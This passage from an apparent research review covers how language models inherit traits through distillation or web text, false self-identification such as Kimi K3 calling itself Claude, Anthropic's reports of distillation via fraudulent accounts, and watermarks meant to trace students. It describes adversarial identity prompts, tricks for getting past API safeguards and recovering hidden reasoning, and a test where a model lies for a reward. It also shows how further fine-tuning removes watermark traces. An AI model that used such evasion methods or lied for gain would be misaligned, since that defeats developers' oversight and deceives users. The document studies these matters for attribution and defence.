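Fortier's team goes too far in concluding that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own model learned the sandwich after five to seven copies of the example. "Serendipity" is another exception. In Parikh's tests, the OLMo base model never picked the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, including some in which an artificial random-word tool returns it. Nobody has removed those examples and retrained the model, so they remain a suspected source.

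Base models from different developers also give similar answers without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues began the text like an assistant's reply ("Sure! Happy to help"), base models from Meta, Ai2 and Alibaba all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, the most common comparison was a river in Meta's Llama and a thief in the other two. These patterns must come from pretraining, but pretraining text includes both old human writing and recent chatbot answers, so the similarities could reflect either convergence or indirect inheritance.

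### AI-written text and the dates of models

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the text on the open web is AI text, which makes indirect inheritance possible on a large scale. Their estimate doesn't show how much of models' agreement comes from such text. The direct test would be to pretrain one model on a crawl and another on the same crawl with the AI-written pages replaced by human writing, with several runs of each. Deleting the AI-written pages without replacing them could give a misleading result, as deletion did when Google DeepMind removed the answers behind Gemini's date confusion.

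Fortier and colleagues found that one example was enough to amplify a model's favourite, which suggests that a little AI text could matter if it repeats what a model already prefers. But that example was one of about a thousand in fine-tuning, while a web page is one of billions in pretraining.

A cheaper approach uses dates. Suppose an investigator suspects that a teacher T spread a habit. Models whose training data ended before T's release cannot have learned it from T. The investigator can compare them with later models and subtract the change in resemblance to a control model C, whose text the later models could not have seen:

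$$D = \left[S_{\text{after}}(T) - S_{\text{before}}(T)\right] - \left[S_{\text{after}}(C) - S_{\text{before}}(C)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the average similarity to T or C. In a made-up example, similarity to T rises by 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.75, and similarity to C rises by 0.12, from 0.58 to 0.70. Then $D$ is 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, and the other four fifths of the rise in similarity to T would have happened without T.

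Even a large $D$ would not distinguish deliberate copying from exposure through web text, because both become possible when T is released. Newer models also have more post-training and better data, which may bring them closer to T's style if C lacks that style. A model can be released many months after its training data ends. And if T took the habit from an earlier model, the "before" group may already have it. The design is most convincing for ruling out T as the origin of a habit, since a habit that was common before T existed did not start with T.

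In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) followed 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the releases into nine periods and compared models from different companies within each. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. All 1,000 resamplings of the models showed a decline on both.

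These figures are not centred on the release of any one teacher model, and Patel's team notes that they cannot account for distillation or shared training data. The trend also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared five model families between 2024 and 2026 and found that embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. In Parikh's census, the overall move towards the common answers was no longer statistically significant when small and large models were each compared only with models in their own size group.

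Testing older base models is a more direct way to check whether AI text created the shared favourites. Some were trained on corpora that predate ChatGPT, such as C4 and the Pile. If these models already rank oak and the river first, chatbots did not create those preferences, although later AI text may have strengthened them. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because older models are also smaller and weaker.

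### A similarity score that researchers called distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat similarity as a direct measure of distillation in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. A judge model rated how closely other models' answers matched GPT-4o's on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the closest. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

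Results for models with known teachers show that the score doesn't measure the degree of distillation. Lee's team describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it scored 4.05, below Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. On maths problems, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B scored 3.78 against its teacher, R1. R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's own o1 (4.50). If the score measured distillation, R1 would be more heavily distilled from o1-preview than the Llama model is from R1.

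The team did check that copying raises the score. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on the evaluation data scored 3.55 on one set of prompts after the first round and 4.22 after the third. The check did not show that the score stays low when answers are similar for other reasons. Testing that would have required models trained in similar ways but without GPT answers.

Their second measure used adversarial prompts to make models claim a false identity, such as GPT or Claude. The figures below are the success rates.

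| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than aligned ones, but web text explains the base models' higher scores better. Base models have read many chatbot conversations and articles about ChatGPT, and nobody has yet taught them their own name. If developers had introduced the false names by fine-tuning on a rival's answers, the aligned versions should score higher. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest web text as the source for the Qwen base model. The Llama figures also fit, since the 70B base model has the highest rate in the table, although its aligned version resembled GPT-4o less than any other model tested.

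The table does not rule out deliberate copying. A developer can add a teacher model's answers to the pretraining data, which would also raise the base model's rate, or fine-tune on a rival's answers and then train the model to stop giving the rival's name. Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, so a low rate does not prove independence.

Qwen-Max's answers are harder to explain by web text alone. About 32% of its false identities referred to Claude, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. The same company made both, so a general web crawl would probably have exposed them to similar names. Claude's answers may have entered Qwen-Max's training data, either deliberately or through a public dataset. Lee's team infers that Qwen-Max "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms", but the evidence is that Qwen-Max used Claude's name and some similar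 phrasing. To support the claim, the team would have needed to compare which requests the two models refuse and include a control model that was not trained on Claude's answers.

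## Models that call themselves by another model's name

Lee's team used adversarial prompts to make models give a false name, but many models give one when a user simply asks who they are. People often argue that if a model calls itself Claude, its developer must have trained it on Claude's answers.

The argument became prominent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude soon spread on social media. The White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, citing information held by the US government. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot based on account records, so neither accusation depended on K3 calling itself Claude.

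A model can only get its own name right if its developer supplied that name, in training or in a system prompt. Otherwise, it uses whatever name its training data associates with AI assistants.

### Spark, DeepSeek and an early search for the cause

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and sent a user who asked about its programming interface to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed common datasets that contained OpenAI links. The best-known case came later, when DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT to early users. DeepSeek has admitted that its web data contained OpenAI answers, which suggests a similar explanation.

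Li's team asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping at the first mistake. Seven models (26%) made one. The team also counted wrong or vague descriptions of a model's purpose as mistakes, so the 26% is not purely a rate of false names. Spark made no mistakes. By then it answered every such question with the same sentence about iFlytek, which shows how completely a developer can remove the trait.

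To find the cause, the team compared the grammar of the models' answers to a public set of questions. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of part of speech $i$ in two models' answers, the distance between the models is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

Two sizes of GPT-2 were close together, at 0.9. The models that misidentified themselves were much further from the models they had named, so Li and colleagues concluded that the mistakes were hallucinations and that no developer had reused another's model.

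The test could probably detect a renamed copy of ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence against distillation. Jang and colleagues found that uncalibrated grammatical distances can fail to reveal a known teacher. Calling the error a "hallucination" only describes it, since the model must have learned the name "ChatGPT" somewhere. The team also assumed from the start that the developers had acted in good faith, which is the point in dispute.

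### How common false names are

Two surveys in 2026 covered many more models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, from March, sent 102 models 56 queries each, in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. The queries included "What is your name?" and plain greetings. The survey left out another 25 models because every available hosting service added hidden instructions, which can supply a name or mask one. A screenshot of a chat has the same problem, because it doesn't show what instructions the model received.

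In that survey, 38 models called themselves by another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and DeepSeek-V3 in 16%. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

In a larger survey, 190 models answered eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a false name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

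The share of models that *ever* give a false name depends heavily on how often researchers ask. If a model gives one with probability $q$ per answer, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model that gives a false name in 0.3% of its answers has a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers and a 62% chance in 320. So the rise from 37% of models (38 of 102) to about 60% does not show that false names became more common. A single false name is also weak evidence, since most models will produce one if users ask often enough.

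Whether a model keeps giving the same false name is more informative. When Kimi K2, a later version of it and Kimi K2.5 gave a false name, that name was Claude about 95 to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave false names in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen different ones, and the most common accounted for less than half. Perceptron seems to have no settled name, while the Kimi models had learned a particular wrong one.

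### Claude models that say they are DeepSeek or Qwen

Anthropic's models make the same mistake. In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false names only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. In the larger survey, an Anthropic model said in Chinese that it was Qwen, developed by Alibaba Cloud. Claude Opus 4.8 also gave false names only in Chinese.

A model that calls itself by another model's name was not necessarily distilled from that model. When Claude calls itself DeepSeek or Qwen in Chinese, Chinese web text is a simpler explanation than Anthropic having trained it on the outputs of weaker Chinese models. In much of that text, an assistant that introduces itself is DeepSeek or Qwen, so a model that has learned its own name mainly in English may give one of those names instead. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this explanation against Claude's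 training data.

Other models' answers also depend on the language. Qwen2.5 models never gave a false name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish, possibly because Alibaba taught them their name mostly in Chinese. Across all models, false names were least common in English and most common in Japanese.

The web explanation for Claude might also apply to Kimi, but the two cases differ. Kimi models call themselves Claude in English, and they use that name far more often than any other false name.

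### The tests of Kimi K3

The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis of K3's claims to be Claude. Greenblatt sampled 48 answers to identity questions from K3 and 48 from each comparison model. K3 claimed to be Claude in seven of its answers, while the Qwen and GPT models never did.

If all the answers were independent and K3 were no more likely than Qwen to claim the name Claude, the chance that all seven claims would come from K3 would be about 0.6%. However, most of the seven came from one wording of the question, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent answers would be. The difference could also reflect how thoroughly each developer taught its model its own name, rather than what K3 learned about Claude. Qwen's training data may have included just as much about Claude, but Qwen may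 have been better trained to call itself Qwen.

Greenblatt's second test used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. K3 completed these replies with dated identifiers like "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", the string a programmer uses to request Claude Opus 4.5. Real Claude models do not give their own current identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tends to call itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

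Some people inferred that Moonshot had trained K3 on records from Anthropic's API, which include a model identifier with each answer. That would explain why K3 gives an identifier that it could not have copied from Claude's descriptions of itself. But the identifiers are public, and programmers include them in code that they post on the web. Counting how often the identifiers appear next to assistants' replies in a recent web crawl would help show whether web text alone could explain K3's answer.

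Even if the records came from Anthropic's interface, this identifier would indicate Claude Opus 4.5, not Fable, the model the White House accused Moonshot of distilling.

When K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company that K3 should avoid claiming as its maker, that company was OpenAI about three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may therefore have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT. Greenblatt also found that K3 talks about its values the way Claude does, but its reasoning is more like that of OpenAI's models.

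### What happens when a model is told that it is Claude

Another test is whether a model behaves differently when given a different name. In July 2026, two researchers compared the behaviour of seven models with and without a one-line system prompt, such as "You are Claude". They reasoned that a model trained on many of Claude's answers might have learned Claude as a separate character, which the name would bring out, or might have learned only the name, or might have blended Claude's habits into its ordinary behaviour.

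Users had also seen GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, call itself Claude. On six questions about topics that China censors, it gave uncensored answers 17% of the time when it was given no name and 85% of the time when it was told it was Claude. But prompts that merely placed its developer in the West raised the figure to between 62% and 81%, while placing the developer in Beijing raised it only to 27%. Much of the change therefore seems to depend on where GLM is told its developer is based.

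The researchers also tested whether the models would lie for a promised reward. In one scenario, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document that it never received, and says that only candidates who answer yes will get the job. GLM lied in 63 to 69% of such tests with no system prompt, and in 22% when prompted to be Claude. Other assistant identities lowered the rate to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. The name "Claude" had no clear effect beyond that of any other assistant's name.

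Kimi K3 lied in about 1% of tests, whatever name it was given. It wasn't useful for testing censorship, because Moonshot's servers blocked 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model. On Xinjiang, the only topic that wasn't blocked, K3 gave the official Chinese position under every name.

Claude and GPT differ more in their wording than in their honesty, so wording is the better trait to compare. The figures are shares of answers in the tests of lying.

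| Model | Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM, no name | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM, as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi, no name | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi, as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When GLM answered as Claude, it became more like Sonnet in the first two habits and less like it in the other two. The researchers think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. They compared it only with Sonnet 4.6, so it may also have learned the habits of an older Claude model. They chose these habits by hand, and a different selection could give a different result.

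Kimi's wording hardly changed. The researchers think this means that any Claude text in its training had blended into its one ordinary assistant character. But a model that had never learned from Claude's answers would not change either. Kimi's ordinary answers use Claude's characteristic opening about an eighth as often as Sonnet's do, and they use em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2's.

The researchers conclude only that both models have learned something about Claude as an identity, and do not regard their results as proof of distillation. Most models accept almost any name in a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten attempts, whereas Kimi agreed that it was Claude in only five.

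### Learning a name that the data never mentions

An experiment from July 2026 shows that replacing a model's name throughout its answers does not necessarily stop a model trained on them from using the original name. K3 might therefore have called itself Claude even if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers and changed "Claude" to "Kimi" throughout the data. Some people regard K3's mistake as evidence against distillation because they think a careful copier would have prevented it by removing the name.

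The researchers took about 1,000 everyday questions from a public dataset and collected answers from several models. They removed every example that mentioned an AI model or company, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. As a control, they used the dataset's original human-written answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

These are the results for the base version of OLMo 3 32B, whose pretraining data is public.

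| Source of the fine-tuning answers | Says it is GPT | Says it is Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 54.0% |

Compared with human answers, Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the rate at which this model claimed to be Claude by 50 percentage points, and GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it claimed to be GPT by 25 points. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on it.

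The students seem to have recognised their teacher's style from pretraining. OLMo 3's corpus contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, and some of its web pages include conversations in which Claude gives its name. A model that has learned to associate Claude's style with the name Claude can infer the name after fine-tuning has taught it to write in that style. Eight of nine base models called themselves GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The exception was Pythia, whose corpus predates ChatGPT. Unlike subliminal learning, this effect does not require the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

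To test the role of style, the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have many cities") and trained three models on the result. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so the content of the answers must also have contributed.

Each setup had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuned chat models also varied much more than base models. NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed, perhaps because NVIDIA had trained them more thoroughly on their own name.

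A developer who distils Claude can therefore end up with a model that calls itself Claude, even after deleting every mention of the name from the training data. But a model that picked up Claude's style without distillation, from web text, a public dataset or similar graders, might call itself Claude for the same reason. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to train a model on answers that people wrote in Claude's style.

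The control group provides some indirect support. After training on answers written by humans, OLMo's rate of claiming to be GPT rose by 20 percentage points. Part of the increase came from OLMo naming any AI more often (in 62.5% of answers, up from 50.0%), but GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51% to 73%. Evidently, just learning to answer questions like an assistant can lead a model to call itself by the name of the most famous assistant.

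### Which details would separate the explanations

The name a model calls itself is useful evidence when it differs from what we would expect from web text. Before fine-tuning, OLMo called itself GPT about six times as often as Claude. A model that learned its name from similar text should mostly say ChatGPT in English, so Kimi K2's near-exclusive use of the name Claude needs another explanation.

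Training a model not to call itself ChatGPT could partly explain why it calls itself Claude. Untuned OLMo named GPT in 25.6% of answers, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. Claude makes up 11% of these mentions, or 39% if GPT is excluded. That is still well below Kimi's 95 to 100%, though Claude probably appears more often in newer web text. General web text is a less likely source if the model also gives the same false name in languages where other assistants dominate the web.

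A model that calls itself by an exact version name may have learned from a different version. The students in the naming experiment usually gave the name of an older, more widely discussed model than their real teacher. For example, a Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An old version name could therefore come from a newer teacher or from web text. A current version name is stronger evidence of inheritance, especially if it was rare on the web when the model's training data ended.

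A change in behaviour is evidence of inheritance only if it goes beyond what any assistant's name would produce and matches the real Claude. A lack of change proves little, because a model can learn from Claude and still keep its original politics. In the same experiment, a large Qwen chat model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Sonnet 4's text, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as complex and contested.

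As with other traits, a model cannot get a false name from a teacher released after its training data ended. Results can also depend on the date of the test. On 17 July 2026, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers to the researchers who later changed its system prompt. When they repeated the test three days later through the same service, it called itself Kimi all ten times, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 further answers. Moonshot had probably changed something on its servers. Investigators can avoid this problem by testing a downloaded copy of the weights, which stays the same.

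## Access logs, training records and planted marks

Anthropic did not have to compare Kimi's answers with Claude's to accuse Moonshot of distillation, because it had records of the accounts that were querying Claude. Such records do not depend on how alike two models are. But a claim that a trait came from another company's model has four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The student's developer sent queries to the teacher.
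2. It kept the answers.
3. It trained a released model on them.
4. That training gave the model the trait.

Access logs are good evidence for the queries and get weaker with each later part.

### The February 2026 accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

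Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. If accurate, this is strong evidence that people at these companies used Claude on a large scale, but outsiders cannot check it because the post describes the logs without including them.

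The logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic had to infer from the requests how the companies used the answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful mainly as training data. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would behave this way, but the behavior does not show which answers went into the model MiniMax released.

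The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the size of any influence. DeepSeek's share was less than 1%, but about 1,000 answers from Claude were enough to make some open models call themselves Claude.

DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, a DeepSeek model may have learned from Claude's text to evade questions that Claude itself would answer, and an investigator would not find the same evasiveness in Claude.

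### Alibaba, Moonshot and the September report

According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter dated 10 June 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives larger figures for Alibaba and covers several other companies. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

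| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Use of the answers, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Shown to Kimi users, some saved for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Shown to some DeepSeek users, some saved for training |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Preparing reasoning data to train GLM models |
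| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data |

Some of these logs show that a company kept Claude's answers, because it later sent material from them back to Claude. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude for cleaning, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days.

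The evidence for training is harder to judge. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of Qwen, but doesn't explain how it knows. It may have learned this from the requests, since Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build their training infrastructure, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used it to launch and monitor training runs. Exchanges from May to July could have influenced only a Qwen version still in training then, but the report gives no training dates.

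Moonshot's case also complicates tests of similarity. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to some users of outside coding tools. Anyone testing these models through the companies' servers might therefore have compared Claude with itself. If "Kimi" called itself Claude in such a test, the answer may have come from Claude rather than from a Kimi model trained on Claude's outputs.

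A company that doesn't appear in the logs may still have obtained a model's outputs. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies may have used even a well-documented group of accounts.

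None of these records links a particular trait to Claude's answers. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models but that dangerous capabilities can, even when the training data contains little about them. It bases the claim about capabilities on its own research, though its report does not describe the experiments.

If Anthropic has kept the text of the exchanges, it could use the answers it sent to Alibaba in a teacher-swapping experiment on an open base model, while outsiders can only collect new answers.

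### Accusers and accused

OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to the US House committee on China in February 2026. OpenAI had observed activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. It also reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). These details are evidence that DeepSeek's staff queried OpenAI's models, but they do not show which DeepSeek model, if any, learned from the answers.

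Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's September report does not support the part about Fable, since the only attempt to distil Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have had other evidence.

The accused companies have said little, which is not evidence for or against the allegations. Liu noted in February, in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* found no official denial from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June or, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian,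 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), in September.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the accusation against Moonshot in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry says the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is reasonable for a teacher model released only days earlier, but it depends on how long collection and fine-tuning take, and a developer can collect answers from older models in the meantime.

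The accusers have commercial reasons to publicise these cases. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for tighter US controls on chip exports. In *Fortune*, Osmonbekov (2026) linked the dispute with Alibaba to whether Anthropic could defend its technical lead, a question for investors ahead of its public offering. These motives don't make the logs false, but they are a good reason for an independent audit of the logs.

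### What developers publish about their own models

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can establish what a model learned from without anyone making an accusation, but the information is scattered. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a system called ModSleuth to collect it. Starting from one model, AI agents gather the official papers, documentation and code, and work out which models and datasets each name refers to. They record every dependency with the passage that supports it, then repeat the process for each model and dataset they find.

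The team applied ModSleuth to four well-documented releases: Ai2's Olmo 3 and DR Tulu, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a separate check by a Claude model confirmed, compared with 314 for the best system working from a single prompt. Nobody has a complete list to compare this with, and the researchers gave up trying to make one by hand after many hours on a single model.

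A wider count of everything upstream of the four releases came to 1,654 dependencies. Only 28 involved one model starting from another's weights, while 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, mostly with other models. A family tree based on weights would miss nearly all of these.

Some links are indirect. SmolLM3 trained on maths pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from Llama's ratings of educational value, but SmolLM3's documentation does not name Llama as a source.

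ModSleuth finds only what developers declare, so a model with few recorded dependencies may just have a developer that discloses little. The totals also depend on the counting rules. Hong and colleagues, who traced 15 model families by hand, recorded 1,357 dependencies for the Olmo 3 family, whereas ModSleuth's wider count is only 481.

Models from separate developers can share a teacher. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train its distilled Llama and Qwen models, one of which helped generate maths data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. If Olmo and Nemotron share a habit with R1, both could have inherited it from R1 without either learning it from the other. Ai2 also used a public NVIDIA dataset but kept only the reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models, so a record that named only the dataset's publisher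 would misidentify the teacher.

The assistant version of Olmo 3 also learned from other models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 replaced answers by older GPT models with new ones from GPT-4.1 and removed the reasoning from some examples. But Ai2 started this training from the weights of the version already trained to reason, so a trait of R1 could have remained in the weights even though the new examples no longer contained R1's reasoning.

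These records establish which answers a released model trained on, whereas Anthropic's logs can't establish this for Qwen. To find out whether those answers produced a given trait, researchers still have to change the answers and train again, as Google DeepMind did with Olmo's prompts.

### Watermarks that a student learns

A developer can also plant a mark in its model's text and look for it in other models. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be equally suitable, and the model normally picks one at random. With a statistical watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the mark, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches the key's choices more often than expected by chance.

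In one simple type of watermark, the key labels a share $\gamma$ of the possible next tokens as "green" at each point, and the teacher slightly favours these. If a suspected student writes $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the strength of the evidence is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, an unconnected model should write about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000. A count of 5,200 gives $z = 4$, and a score that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. The formula treats the tokens as independent, so testers count a repeated phrase only once.

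Convergence cannot explain a match between a model's output and the key used to mark a text, because the key is random and unrelated to the corpora, graders or tasks that two developers share. A model that never learned from the marked text, directly or through another model, is no more likely to match this key than any other key.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues found that fine-tuning on watermarked text left a clear trace in the student, an effect they called "radioactivity". Training on unwatermarked text was hard to detect under realistic conditions. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that covers this work, reports p-values of about $10^{-32}$ after full fine-tuning and $10^{-11}$ after a form of low-rank adaptation. For a tester with access to the student's weights, the p-value was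 still below $10^{-10}$ when only 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked.

A company that copies marked answers may not notice anything wrong. In *TextSeal* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on watermarked maths solutions performed about as well as one trained on unmarked solutions.

Testers usually have only the suspect's text, and older methods often fail in that case. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger method, developed at Meta. Testers feed the suspect's text to a small model of their own and calculate how that model's weights would have to change to make the text more likely. They do the same for the teacher's text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and remove the directions of change that unmarked models share. If the real key matches the suspect better than every decoy does, the p-value is 1/1,000.

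Across 1,200 students of 24 designs, this method detected 79% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the older method. These figures are for a watermark that depends on one preceding token. With three preceding tokens, detection fell to 45% for this method and about 1% for the older one.

The Meta team also modified 3-billion-parameter students after distillation. The figures below are for one preceding token and a false positive rate of 1%.

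| Change after distillation | Students detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Storing the weights at 8-bit precision | 100% |
| Removing 10% of the weights | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual maths | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning | 1% |

Reinforcement learning left the mark easy to detect, but further fine-tuning on general reasoning reduced detection to chance. A tester with the weights and the original marked answers could still detect the mark in 82% of the students fine-tuned this way. Detection also depends on the subject of the test, since students that had learned from marked maths answers showed almost no trace of the mark in ordinary chat.

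### Marked text from the web

A watermark match shows that the student was trained on marked text, but not how its developer got that text or which other traits the student inherited from it. The developer may have queried the teacher, bought transcripts, downloaded a public dataset or collected marked pages in a web crawl.

The amount of marked text needed for detection helps to distinguish these routes. In the Meta experiments with three preceding tokens, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the 1,900 training examples carried the mark, and exceeded 90% once three quarters did. A positive result would therefore be hard to explain by a few stray examples, though a public dataset made up mostly of one model's answers could still explain it. A developer that mixes answers from many teachers, as Ai2 does, could use each teacher deliberately without any one mark being detectable.

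Web exposure may become a better explanation as more marked text circulates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would carry a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Other major developers are adding their own watermarks. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues also tested SynthID and detected 96% of 50 student models at a 1% false positive rate when the watermark used three preceding tokens.

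Claude's watermark can't settle the accusations against Alibaba and the others, because the exchanges Anthropic counted took place before the watermark was introduced. It may also be of limited use in similar cases, many of which involve coding. Code and factual text allow few choices of wording, so they carry less of the mark.

Other researchers are designing marks for students to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) selects the tokens that teach a student the mark most efficiently, so the teacher's answers lose less quality. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) plants a mark through scores alone. Its students never saw text from the grading model, but the mark appeared in both the form of their answers and how they solved problems. Such a mark could help in cases like DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader, where a watermark in Claude's prose would not reach the student.

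### Records that would make later tracing possible

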